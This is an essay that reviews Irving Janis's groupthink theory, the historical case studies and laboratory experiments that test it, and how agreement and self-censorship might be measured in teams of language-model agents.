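# Groupthink: what the evidence supports, and what it can predict about teams of language-model agents

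## What did Janis claim groupthink is?

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to a failure of close-knit groups, in which members want agreement so much that they stop weighing their options. He built the theory in the 1970s from the records of American presidents, admirals and their advisers. Developers now have several copies of a language model work on one task and discuss it before settling on an answer. To judge whether a theory about government committees can predict how such teams behave, we have to start with what Janis claimed, because everyday use of the word leaves out most of his theory.

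William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in his 1952 *Fortune* article *Groupthink*. He meant "a rationalized conformity", an openly held philosophy that the group's values are right and good as well as expedient. He distinguished this from instinctive conformity, which he considered a perennial human failing. He was complaining about a national mood, which he found in schools, company life and magazine fiction. Janis, in his 1971 *Psychology Today* article *Groupthink*, applied the word to committees and to something their members do without noticing. He said he wanted it to sound sinister, like the newspeak in George Orwell's *1984*.

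Janis enlarged the theory over the next eleven years. In a 1972 book, he drew on four American fiascos (the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam) and two successes (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). He named four antecedents, meaning conditions that make groupthink more likely. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis added two more while studying the Watergate cover-up for the 1982 edition, which were similar ideology among members and high stress from outside threats. Janis then added low self-esteem, though he did not see it in the Watergate group.

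*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) quotes the definition from that edition, which describes groupthink as a mode of thinking in a cohesive in-group whose members' striving for unanimity comes to "override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". Under this definition, whether a group fell into groupthink depends on how its members thought, not on how the decision turned out.

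### The causal chain

The chain starts with cohesion, which is whatever binds members to a group. Janis wrote of amiability, esprit de corps and the feeling of being accepted, but never settled on a way to measure cohesion. He accepted a finding from social psychology that people who feel more accepted by a group show less overt conformity to its norms, presumably because they have less to fear from speaking up. But he argued that as this kind of conformity shrinks, a second kind grows. Members of a warm group feel an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, even when nobody threatens them.

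Janis next lists structural faults, which are missing safeguards. The group may be insulated, so no outsider hears the plan and objects to it. The leader may promote a solution instead of staying impartial. The group may have no tradition of making decisions methodically, and its members may share so much background and ideology that nobody sees the matter differently.

Janis thought groupthink most likely in situations where an outside threat puts the members under stress and they have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Their self-esteem may also be temporarily low because they have recently failed, the task looks too hard, or every available option seems morally wrong. When every option seems wrong, he reasoned, each member comes to depend on the group for "his self-image as a decent human being" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine), and so works harder to keep it united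 when the policy is harsher.

These conditions produce concurrence-seeking, the tendency to strive for agreement, which is central to the model. In 1971 Janis explained it as a form of mutual support, in which people who share responsibility for a vital decision protect one another's self-esteem and calm. Most of the eight symptoms of groupthink can be read as ways of doing this. An illusion of invulnerability lowers anxiety about risk, and collective rationalization makes the risks look smaller. Belief in the group's morality prevents guilt, and a contemptuous view of the enemy adds pride. Two of the symptoms also reinforce each other. Members with doubts keep quiet, the others take their silence for agreement, and the apparent unanimity persuades everyone that the shared view must be true.

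Janis argued that a group in this state makes its decision badly in seven recognisable ways, which lowers the decision's chance of success. The table uses Janis's codes for the parts of the model, as Rose reports them.

| Stage | Variables | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cohesion | The decision-makers form a cohesive group | 1 |
| B1. Structural faults | Insulation; lack of impartial leadership; no norms requiring methodical procedure; homogeneity of members | 4 |
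| B2. Provocative situation | High stress from external threats; temporary low self-esteem from recent failures, from excessive difficulty, or from moral dilemmas | 4 |
| Concurrence-seeking | The tendency that A, B1 and B2 jointly produce | not counted |
| C. Symptoms, type I: overestimation of the group | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's inherent morality | 2 |
| C. Symptoms, type II: closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization; stereotypes of out-groups | 2 |
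| C. Symptoms, type III: pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; direct pressure on dissenters; self-appointed mindguards | 4 |
| D. Defects in deciding | Incomplete survey of alternatives; incomplete survey of objectives; failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice; failure to reappraise rejected alternatives; poor information search; selective bias in processing information; no contingency plans | 7 |
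| Outcome | Low probability of success | not counted |

Researchers usually refer to 24 variables, though the number depends partly on how they are counted. The table has 24 entries because it lists low self-esteem three times, once for each cause. Listing it once and adding concurrence-seeking and the outcome also gives 24.

### The Bay of Pigs as Janis told it

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Eisenhower directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1960 to plan the removal of Fidel Castro, and his successor, John F. Kennedy, approved the plan in 1961 despite misgivings. Cuban exiles whom the CIA had recruited and armed landed in Cuba on 17 April 1961. HistoryNet reports that Castro's forces trapped them at their beachhead and overwhelmed them. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Kennedy School of Government teaching case, describes Kennedy refusing to send military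 help, knowing that some 1,400 men would be captured or killed.

Kennedy asked afterwards how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis did not think stupidity was the explanation, because the group included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; and the historian Arthur Schlesinger. He looked instead at how its members had dealt with one another.

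Janis documented the leader's conduct better than the other antecedents. Kennedy raised more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room, yet at every meeting he let the CIA's representatives refute each doubt on the spot instead of asking whether others shared it. The group was also insulated, which is another antecedent. Three outsiders, including the undersecretary of state, Chester Bowles, had learned of the plan and objected strongly, but Rusk never passed their objections on. Janis hardly mentions stress or low self-esteem in his 1971 account of this case, which covers symptoms much more fully than causes.

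Janis found many of the symptoms in the Bay of Pigs discussions. The group believed that it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan had begun to leak. It assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a single surprise attack, that his army was weak, and that Castro was not clever enough to put down an uprising. When Senator J. William Fulbright came by invitation to voice his misgivings, Kennedy heard him out and moved to the next item on the agenda. Schlesinger had set out his objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, but in the meetings he asked only a few timid questions, and he later reproached himself bitterly for it. At the decisive meeting, Kennedy asked each member to vote but skipped Schlesinger, whose doubts he knew. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, privately told Schlesinger not to push the matter further because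 the president had made up his mind. Janis called a person who does this a mindguard, someone who shields the group from unwelcome thoughts as a bodyguard shields it from attack. Schlesinger remembered a mood of "assumed consensus", though the president, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan. Janis took his examples of collective rationalization from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor.

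One of the resulting defects was that no adviser questioned the CIA's planners about their picture of Castro's forces. *Groupthink Precis*, Domsalla's study notes on the 1982 book, lists the six miscalculations that Janis counted. Besides the three about Castro's strength and the one about secrecy, the group assumed that the exiles' morale was so high that they would need no American support, and that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed. The escape route was the closest thing the group had to a contingency plan.

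Janis used the missile crisis of 1962 as his comparison case. Nearly the same men, advising the same president, considered a wide range of options and kept revisiting the ones they had first rejected. Because the individuals had hardly changed, he concluded that the cause must lie in the circumstances of deliberation. Several of his remedies reverse an antecedent: leaders should hold back their preferences at the start, and outside groups should work on the same question in parallel. Later historians dispute his reading of the cases, but if circumstances do produce groupthink, someone who knows the circumstances can predict it, in principle even in a new kind of group.

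### How far Janis meant the model to reach

Janis qualified his theory more than most people who use the word do. He did not think that all cohesive groups suffer from groupthink. He thought any of them might occasionally show a mild tendency toward it without harming the decision, and that a group with defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably do better than any member alone. In *Groupthink*, a critical review, the management scholar Aldag (2022) writes that Janis's theory treats moderate to high cohesion as necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. Laboratory experiments have given this central condition little support.

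Janis also distinguished the "hot" thinking people do about vital, emotionally charged issues such as war from the "cold" thinking of routine problem-solving. Hot decisions cause stress, which leads people to avoid unwelcome information by searching less, distorting warnings and forgetting selectively. Aldag concludes that Janis never meant the model for the range of settings to which others have applied it. According to a McGraw Hill textbook, the political scientist Alexander George thought Janis was partly to blame for this wider use, because he had not made it clear enough that concurrence-seeking arises under severe stress.

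George's complaint has some merit. In the 1971 article, Janis himself accepted that companies, and any other organisation that leaves its decisions to small, close-knit groups, might show the symptoms. The two statements are compatible if the theory is limited by situation rather than by type of organisation. It would then cover a board facing ruin but not the same board choosing office furniture. Many later applications ignore that distinction.

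Janis also set a demanding standard for diagnosing groupthink. In a 1989 book quoted by Aldag, he wrote that finding a few of the eight symptoms is not enough. An investigator has to show that "practically all the symptoms were manifested" and that the antecedents and the defects in decision-making were also present.

### Words for agreement and silence

Five terms that people often run together need separate meanings, because a group can show one of them without the others.

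- **Conformity** is a change of answer towards the group's that happens because the group gave it. A man guesses that a jar holds 300 sweets, hears three friends say 500, and raises his guess to 450.
- **Compliance** is agreeing in public while disagreeing in private. A dinner guest finds the soup too salty and joins the table in praising it.
- **Internalization** is coming to hold privately the view that the group has stated. A new employee hears every day that a certain supplier is unreliable, and after a year she believes it and says so at home.
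- **Self-censorship** is leaving a doubt unspoken. A passenger thinks the driver has missed the turning and says nothing.
- **Convergence** is members' answers becoming more alike, whatever the cause. Two pupils get different results for a sum, each checks the working alone, and both arrive at the right one.

Janis held that groupthink works mainly through internalization, in which members suppress critical thought without intending to. He contrasted this with the deliberate silence of people who fear punishment. Schlesinger, his best witness, fits this account poorly, because he had written down his own view and consciously censored himself in the room. Janis's model includes both internalization and self-censorship. Asking members in private can help distinguish the two, because members who have internalized the group's view will express no dissent.

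### What an agent team is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An agent is a running instance of a language model, with instructions that give it a role or task and often with tools such as a search engine. An agent team is several instances, of the same model or different ones, that communicate only through text while working on a shared task or decision. When one agent writes a message, software copies it into the input of the others, and each replies based on the task, its own instructions and the messages so far. Some designs give every agent the full transcript, while in others a coordinating agent forwards only part of it, so two members may have quite different ideas of what the rest have proposed.

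Janis could show that Schlesinger suppressed a doubt because Schlesinger left a memorandum from before the decision and a memoir from after it. A transcript of agents agreeing comes with no such records, and it is far from clear that an agent has any doubt apart from the text it produces. Researchers therefore need a substitute they can measure. They usually query the agent apart from the discussion, tell it that no other agent will see the reply, and use this private answer. The answer does not prove that the agent holds a belief, since a different wording of the query might have drawn a different answer.

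Most of the five terms can be counted if each agent answers privately before and after a discussion. An agent complies if its public answer moves to the majority's while its private answer stays the same. It internalizes the majority's answer if its private answer also moves because of what the others wrote. It censors itself, in the only sense an experiment can check, if it keeps a dissenting private answer and never mentions it to the team. Convergence can be measured from the public answers alone. Measuring conformity also requires a control run in which the agent answers the same question a second time without seeing any other agent's reply, because a language model may change its answer when asked again, even with no group present.

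## Do the historical cases support the model?

Janis built the model from the same cases that readers usually take as its proof. According to Esser, he drew the symptoms and some of the antecedents from the contrast between the four fiascoes and the two good decisions, so the model fits those cases because he wrote it to fit them. Watergate was the first case Janis chose to test whether the model held elsewhere, and he examined its antecedents and defects more systematically than before. But he also took two new antecedents from it, so Watergate became a source for the model as well as a test of it.

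Choosing cases by their outcomes causes another problem. Suppose 80% of presidential advisory groups are cohesive, and the share is the same among those that decide well and those that decide badly. A historian who collects ten fiascoes will find about eight cohesive groups and may conclude that cohesion is dangerous, although in this example it makes no difference. To find out whether cohesion matters, he would have to compare how often cohesive and uncohesive groups fail, using cases he picked without looking at the outcome. The two successful cases Janis studied help a little, but there are only two, and he knew how they ended as well.

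Knowing how a decision turned out also affects how historians read the record. Someone who knows that the Bay of Pigs landing failed sees Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship, but might have seen it as discretion if the exiles had won. Janis's definition of groupthink does not include the outcome, but historians who apply it nearly always know the outcome beforehand.

### How much depends on the person coding

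The psychologist Bertram Raven and Janis disagreed about how cohesive the Nixon group was during Watergate and which symptoms of groupthink it showed. In 1974, Raven studied the relationships among twelve people in the group and found little mutual attraction or esprit de corps, though the members badly wanted to belong and were loyal to Nixon. Janis replied that only five men made the crucial decisions, and that one of them, John Dean, was on good terms with two of the others at the time. Their conclusions about cohesion therefore depended on whom they counted as members. By Esser's account, they also disagreed about three of the eight symptoms. Raven found a belief in the group's morality but no collective rationalization or stereotyping, while Janis found collective rationalization and stereotyping but no belief in the group's morality.

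Studies of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger have produced a similar range of findings, although the researchers worked from the same official accident report. Moorhead, Ference and Neck found all eight symptoms of groupthink in 1991, and Esser found five in 1995. Rose lists a 2002 analysis by Maier, who considered two of the symptoms and concluded that the launch decision was "not groupthink". Rose tabulated 17 case studies and wrote that each had found evidence of groupthink, which seems inconsistent with Maier's conclusion. Researchers have mostly looked for groupthink where something had gone wrong, so such a count can't show how common it is in decisions generally.

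Hensley and Griffin (1986) applied strict rules of evidence when they studied the decision of Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the 1970 shootings there. Esser reports that they required at least two examples for every antecedent or symptom, never used an example twice, and dropped evidence from a source if another source challenged it. They still found all seven antecedents on their list, seven of the eight symptoms and four of the seven defects. Such rules stop a researcher from using one anecdote to support several parts of the model, but they cannot make up for starting with a decision that was already notorious.

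Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, went further by counting every statement in the presidential commission's report that indicated the presence or absence of some element of the model. Of the 88 they found, statements indicating presence outnumbered the others by two to one, and the ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high. A count is better evidence than a narrative, but the commission was investigating a disaster, so its report dwells on what people did wrong. The count also lacks a baseline. Unless someone codes a successful launch in the same way, we cannot tell whether two to one is unusual for an anxious engineering organisation just before a flight.

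### Bad process and bad outcomes

The best-supported part of the model is its last link, between how a group decides and how things turn out. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined how American presidents handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. The study scored each case for the seven defects in decision-making, such as a poor search for information, and outside experts rated each outcome for its effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. Crises with many defects tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict. Using separate people to rate the outcomes improved on Janis's method, though the scores for process still came from histories written by people who knew what had happened. The study did not test the earlier links in the model because it did not examine what caused the defects.

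In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), Welch argued that newer evidence showed the accounts used to score the Cuban missile crisis were incomplete. If he is right, the accounts of the other 18 cases may be no more reliable, since the missile crisis is the best documented. Welch also doubted the criteria Herek and colleagues used to judge whether a decision process was good.

A later set of cases gives a similar result. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts score the outcomes. Using regression, which estimates how strongly each factor goes with the result, they found that group structure and information handling were both related to outcomes for national interests and the level of conflict. Stress, time pressure and other features of the situation mattered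 very little. This weakens the alternative explanation that desperate situations cause both hasty discussion and bad results, but doesn't rule it out, because a problem can be nearly impossible to solve without being urgent.

Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extends the work to 39 cases across nine administrations. According to a review by Fulton (2010), a former diplomat, structure and process were again related to outcomes, while only one of eleven situational variables was statistically significant. The book uses 37 variables, almost as many as it has cases, so the result for any single variable is less reliable than the broad contrast between process and situation. Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge, and Fulton also notes, that they measured success from only one side, although an adversary's choices also affect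 how a crisis ends.

Business cases give similar evidence. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies in success and in failure, and found that a team's decision process was related to how well it did. But the connection is loose. Yetiv (2003) found signs of groupthink in American decisions during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, which turned out well. Rose, who summarises the study, thought its arguments weak.

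### Which conditions go with the faults

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock made an early attempt to trace the faults back to their causes, using the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. He tested three hypotheses derived from the symptoms, and the data supported two. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in the two good decisions did. They did not disparage their opponents more, though the symptom of stereotyping implies that they would. Esser counts these results as support for the theory, and Janis at least did not choose the evidence himself. But a president announcing a war has reasons to speak simply however the decision was made, and Tetlock relied on Janis's own judgment of which cases were groupthink.

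McCauley re-examined the cases in 1989 and split the missile crisis into two decisions. He argued that Kennedy's group first decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, then carefully considered what form the response should take. He classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as free of it. This gave him eight decisions, all by cohesive groups, which he checked against his own list of eight antecedents. The table shows his results as Esser reports them.

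| Decision | Antecedents present, of 8 | Groupthink | How members came to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Yes | Internalization |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Yes | Compliance |
| Missile crisis: use force | 6 | Yes | Internalization |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Yes | Compliance |
| Advance into North Korea | 5 | Yes | Internalization |
| Missile crisis: choose a blockade | 5 | No | Not applicable |
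| Marshall Plan | 4 | No | Not applicable |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes | Internalization |

The number of antecedents does not predict groupthink. Pearl Harbor has the fewest and counts as groupthink, while the blockade decision has as many as the Bay of Pigs and does not count. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, distinguish three ways to read Janis. On a strict reading, groupthink needs every antecedent, and on an additive reading, it grows with their number. They knew of no published evidence for either. The current evidence better fits a looser reading, in which the result depends on the particular conditions a group faces. That reading is hard to disprove, because a theorist can always attribute the result to the particular mix of conditions.

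McCauley thought the best predictors were insulation, a directive leader and members of similar background and ideology. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not predict which ones decided well. He split the missile crisis into a bad decision and a good one by the same group, and a change in how much the members liked one another is unlikely to explain the difference. But only two decisions counted as good, so reclassifying a single case could change the list of predictors.

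Tetlock returned to the problem in 1992 with Peterson and other colleagues, in a study that Esser considers the most rigorous of the historical work. They used a method called a Q-sort, in which a coder sorts cards into piles, from the least to the most typical of a case. Each card carries a statement about the group, such as "members keep doubts to themselves." Each pile takes a set number of cards, so the coder cannot rate every unfavorable statement as typical and has to choose which ones stand out. Tetlock and colleagues sorted each case as a particular historian had presented it, then measured how closely the result matched sorts they had prepared for an ideal groupthink group, an ideal vigilant group and several other types.

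The Q-sorts covered ten cases, Janis's seven and three more that he had suspected of groupthink. The results matched Janis's judgement on all seven of his. Of the new cases, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fit the groupthink pattern. President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship the Cambodians had seized, did not, and neither did President Carter's attempt to free the American hostages in Iran. An earlier and more casual analysis by Smith had found all eight symptoms in the Iran decision. Carter's rescue failed, so the coders evidently did not label every bad result groupthink, which counts in the method's favour.

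Tetlock and colleagues then ran a path analysis on the same cases. A path analysis starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and estimates how strong each arrow must be to reproduce the correlations in the data. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and from those symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from a provocative situation to concurrence-seeking were weak, and they suggested a simpler model that leaves out both factors.

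The weak result for cohesion is the most serious historical evidence against Janis's theory, since he put cohesion at the start of the causal chain, but it calls for some caution. The researcher chooses the direction of each causal link before the analysis begins, so a good fit does not establish which way causation runs. Janis built the model from seven of the ten cases, which makes the links that held up look better supported than they are. Cohesion hardly varied between cases, so the analysis could not show much effect from it. Rose adds that Tetlock and colleagues defined cohesion as having clear and shared goals, which is quite different from the warmth and acceptance Janis described.

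Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, reached a compatible result on the 19 crises studied by Herek and colleagues. Five conditions were associated with faulty handling of information. Two were structural faults, the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures. The other three were overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity, which Janis had classed as symptoms. Neither a recent failure nor homogeneity, which McCauley had ranked among his best predictors, correlated with faulty decisions. The leadership finding is more consistent across studies, since leadership is also on McCauley's list, and Tetlock and colleagues found strong effects for structural faults, which include it.

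### Belief, obedience and politics

McCauley's table also bears on how groupthink works. Janis stressed internalization, but McCauley found compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. He suggested that compliance may be more likely when group members are less alike. Schlesinger's memorandum is much easier to reconcile with McCauley's explanation than with Janis's.

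Other researchers have found loyalty to a leader rather than the group loyalty Janis looked for. The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart examined the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels. According to Esser, 't Hart found all eight symptoms of groupthink and concluded that esprit de corps was unnecessary. He thought strong ties to Reagan were enough, because members complied in advance with what they believed the president wanted. Raven had seen something similar in Nixon's men. His *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) returned to both cases, this time proposing a "runaway norm", a group standard that escalates.

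Roderick Kramer made the most direct challenge in 1998. He reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs released since Janis wrote. In his account, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially losses that would damage their reputations, and cared much less about preserving a cohesive group than Janis had thought. The decisions may still have been bad, but on this reading the cause was how each president weighed his political risks. Rose classes the study as evidence of political considerations and not necessarily of groupthink.

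Kramer's two cases are also the two in which McCauley found compliance. The readings support each other, since advisers who privately doubt a plan can stay quiet without a shared illusion if they know the president has political reasons to want it. Political calculation can explain why Kennedy was drawn to the invasion, but it explains less well why nobody pressed the CIA's planners on their assessment of Castro's forces, since a humiliating defeat was the worst possible political result. The structural faults Janis identified still help explain that failure. Kramer also read the record in hindsight, though with better documents.

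### Cohesion without groupthink, and the reverse

Two cases come closer than the rest to separating cohesion from the other conditions. Neck and Moorhead (1992) studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jury was cohesive and met all but two of the other antecedent conditions, yet they found no symptoms of groupthink and no defects in its decision-making. The two exceptions were that it had no directive leader and that it followed a methodical procedure, to which they gave most of the credit. Janis could have accepted this case, because he never claimed that cohesion was sufficient for groupthink.

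A group that decides badly without being cohesive is harder for Janis to explain. In a chapter that Fulton quotes, Schafer and Crichlow describe the American group that decided to invade Iraq in 2003 as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". If they are right, a quarrelling group can shut itself off and reason as badly as a friendly one. Janis might have answered that this was some other kind of failure, since groupthink by his definition needs a cohesive group. That answer is consistent with his definition, but it means that cohesion explains little about why groups decide badly. Schafer and Crichlow recommend balancing cohesion with contrary opinion, and think the leader has to do it.

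In the historical cases, leadership and procedure are the most useful predictors of bad decisions. Several sets of cases associate them with faulty deliberation, and faulty deliberation with poor results. The cases cannot settle whether cohesion caused the faults, because historians mostly study small circles of close advisers and have few uncohesive groups for comparison. They also cannot test how Kennedy would have handled the same plan with advisers who disliked one another.

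## What did laboratory experiments find?

An experimenter can give many groups the same problem, change one condition and compare the results. Psychologists have run fewer of these experiments than the theory's fame suggests. Turner and Pratkanis counted roughly one empirical study a year over the theory's first 25 years, which they attributed to the difficulty of studying groups and the large number of variables in Janis's model. Group experiments also need many participants because each group produces only one decision. An experiment with 160 people in groups of four may yield only 40 results.

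Rose lists 15 experiments and describes the design most of them share. Researchers put students into groups of three to six and give them 20 to 40 minutes to make a decision. They vary one or two antecedents, for instance by telling some leaders to push a solution and others to hold back. They record the discussion and hand out a questionnaire. They count the solutions proposed, the facts mentioned and the times members disagreed, and in some studies they also rate the decision.

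### Cohesion

With no measure from Janis to work from, the six main early studies handled cohesion in quite different ways.

| Study | Groups | Source of cohesion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | 40 | Leaders recruited people they knew; the other groups were strangers | What to do about an ageing teacher who cannot keep order |
| Courtright, 1978 | 24 | Members stayed together after a warm-up discussion and heard that they were compatible | How a university should recruit students |
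| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | 40 | A reward for the best-performing group | A problem on which each member held different facts |
| Callaway and Esser, 1984 | 32 | Members heard that a personality test had matched them | Ranking items saved from a burning ship by their survival value |
| Leana, 1985 | 52 | Members had worked together for a semester; the other groups were strangers | Which of six employees to lay off first |
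| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | 45 | Not varied; teams with three months together rated themselves | A decision under severe time pressure |

Flowers ran the first of these experiments. Rajakumar's undergraduate thesis, *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (2019), describes Flowers's procedure. In each group, three students and a trained leader played school officials, and each had facts that the others lacked. Groups of acquaintances proposed about as many solutions and used about as many facts as groups of strangers. Flowers suggested revising the theory so that cohesion was no longer a critical variable, though she noted that the policymakers Janis studied had known one another much longer than the students had, and socially as well as at work.

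Fodor and Smith also found no effect of cohesion. Neither result rules out a moderate effect. An experiment with about 20 cohesive and 20 uncohesive groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly as large as a standard deviation.

Courtright's result is closer to what Janis predicted. A third of the groups heard that time was short and that consensus mattered, a third heard that they had plenty of time and should think of many solutions, and the rest heard only the time limit. The cohesive groups that had been hurried towards consensus disagreed least, which fits Janis's view that cohesion does harm when combined with other conditions. But solution quality did not differ significantly between the groups. The study had only about four groups in each of its six conditions, and the raters agreed only moderately about which solutions were good.

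Callaway and Esser found nothing in their planned analysis. They then re-sorted the groups by how cohesive the members said they had been. In this second analysis, highly cohesive groups without instructions on good procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions, while moderately cohesive groups made the best. Esser counts this as some support for the theory. It is weaker than an ordinary experimental result because the researchers tried this grouping only after the planned one had failed, and because members rated their cohesion after the discussion, which may have shaped their ratings.

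Leana's results were harder to reconcile with Janis's theory. Each member held facts that the others did not, so she could measure self-censorship by counting the facts that went unmentioned, which is more objective than using a questionnaire. Members of the established groups withheld fewer facts than strangers did. Moorhead and Montanari likewise found that more cohesive teams self-censored less and considered more alternatives. However, Esser reports that their more cohesive teams discouraged dissent more, which supports Janis's theory. Aldag describes the same result as a positive effect on dissent, but Esser is probably right, because the variable was the discouragement of dissent.

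Rajakumar argues that experiments have failed to confirm the model because nobody has reproduced the bonds that grow over years of working together, and he recommends testing groups that have existed for at least three years. His objection is fair for groups whose members were only told that they were compatible. But the two studies that found less self-censorship among cohesive members were the ones with the most established groups, so any harm from cohesion would have to appear somewhere between a semester and several years into a group's life. Leana suggested that members censored themselves less because people who know each other are more comfortable speaking their minds. She also pointed out that her cohesive groups had more practice at working together, so familiarity may not be the only cause.

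Mullen and colleagues combined the results of nine laboratory studies in a 1994 meta-analysis and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find signs that cohesion might go with worse decisions in large groups when it consists of members liking one another. They found no such signs for cohesion based on commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Bernthal and Insko had tried to separate liking from commitment a year earlier, with 46 groups of three women. They told each group that it had scored well or badly on a test of problem-solving and on a test of social skills. Groups that believed they were good at the task but poor socially showed the fewest signs of groupthink, and groups that believed they got on well showed more. These signs came from members' own ratings of things like confidence, so they are weak evidence of how well the groups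 decided. In 1998 Hogg and Hains studied 118 groups, comparing groups of friends with others, and found that friendship was associated with weaker identification with the group. Recruiting friends, as Flowers did, may therefore weaken one kind of cohesion while strengthening another. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) tried to avoid this by giving members a shared label and having them discuss what they had in common.

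### Leaders who push a solution

Experiments have supported the role of leadership much more consistently. Flowers told her "closed" leaders to state their preference before the discussion, not to encourage debate of every option, and to stress the importance of agreement. Her "open" leaders waited until the others had spoken and asked for all viewpoints. Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether or not the members knew one another.

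Some of this effect follows directly from the instructions, since groups are likely to list fewer options when an experimenter tells the leader not to encourage discussion. Still, members rarely made up for what the leader left out, even when they held relevant facts. Fodor and Smith avoided the problem by choosing leaders according to personality scores and not telling them how to behave. Groups whose leaders had a strong need for power still shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals.

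In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice, but their members privately agreed with that choice less than members of other groups did with theirs. This is compliance, in which members accept a leader's plan without being persuaded by it, as in McCauley's reading of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. The experiment doesn't rule out internalization, in which members come to believe the leader's view, because twenty minutes with an appointed student leader may be too short for that to happen.

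Moorhead and Montanari found that when leaders promoted a solution, their teams discouraged dissent and believed more strongly in their own morality, as Janis predicted, but considered more alternatives than the other teams. The study measured leadership as it arose in the teams, so it is harder to tell cause from effect.

In 1994 Richardson compared directive with non-directive leaders and measured all eight symptoms. According to Esser, groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mindguarding, and mentioned fewer facts. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions showed more symptoms, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. The two reports have the same first author, the same two manipulated variables and most of the same results, so they probably describe one experiment and should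 not count as two confirmations. Rose notes that leadership affected four of the 15 symptoms and defects measured in the 2001 paper. If leadership had no effect, 15 tests at the usual 5% level would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all four.

The same experiment found that groups of people predisposed to conform did not fall into groupthink more easily. The size of the study is unclear, because Rose lists 459 students in 16 groups, which is impossible if the groups were small and every student took part in a discussion.

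### Procedure, insulation and stress

The evidence on procedure is weaker and depends partly on reanalysis. Courtright's hurried groups and Callaway and Esser's uninstructed groups both did worse on some measure, but only when they were also cohesive. Callaway, Marriott and Esser tested 28 groups of four in 1985, and instructions on good procedure did not improve the groups' decisions. Kameda and Sugimori's work on unanimity rules, which Esser also counts in favour of procedure, was not designed as a test of groupthink. The laboratory evidence for the importance of procedure is therefore weaker than the evidence from the DeLorean jury or the studies of international crises. This may be partly because the experimenters gave their groups a sheet of advice, whereas Janis had in mind a tradition that members had absorbed long before the crisis.

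Only Moorhead and Montanari tested insulation. Esser reports that teams that described themselves as insulated considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, contrary to his predictions. The researchers relied on the teams' own ratings and did not isolate any team from outsiders, so some teams may have felt more insulated because they were struggling.

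The 1985 experiment by Callaway and colleagues was mainly about stress. They reasoned that if people seek agreement because conflict makes them anxious, groups of dominant people, who presumably mind conflict less, should make better decisions. They did, and they also reported less anxiety, talked for longer, and expressed both more agreement and more disagreement. This fits Janis's view that groups seek agreement to cope with stress, though dominant people may differ from others in many ways besides tolerance of conflict.

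In the same year, Gladstein and Reilly came closer to a real crisis by studying 24 teams of business students who ran simulated companies over six days. The teams faced simulated natural disasters, changes in government policy and acts of terrorism, and halfway through the researchers cut the time for decisions from three hours to 45 minutes. Events that threatened heavy financial losses raised stress and made teams use information more narrowly. Time pressure had no clear effect. The study supports one part of the model, the effect of threat on how a group handles information, with a more absorbing task than usual. It did not vary cohesion, and the students picked their own teammates. Schafer and Crichlow, by contrast, found that stress played very little role in their historical cases.

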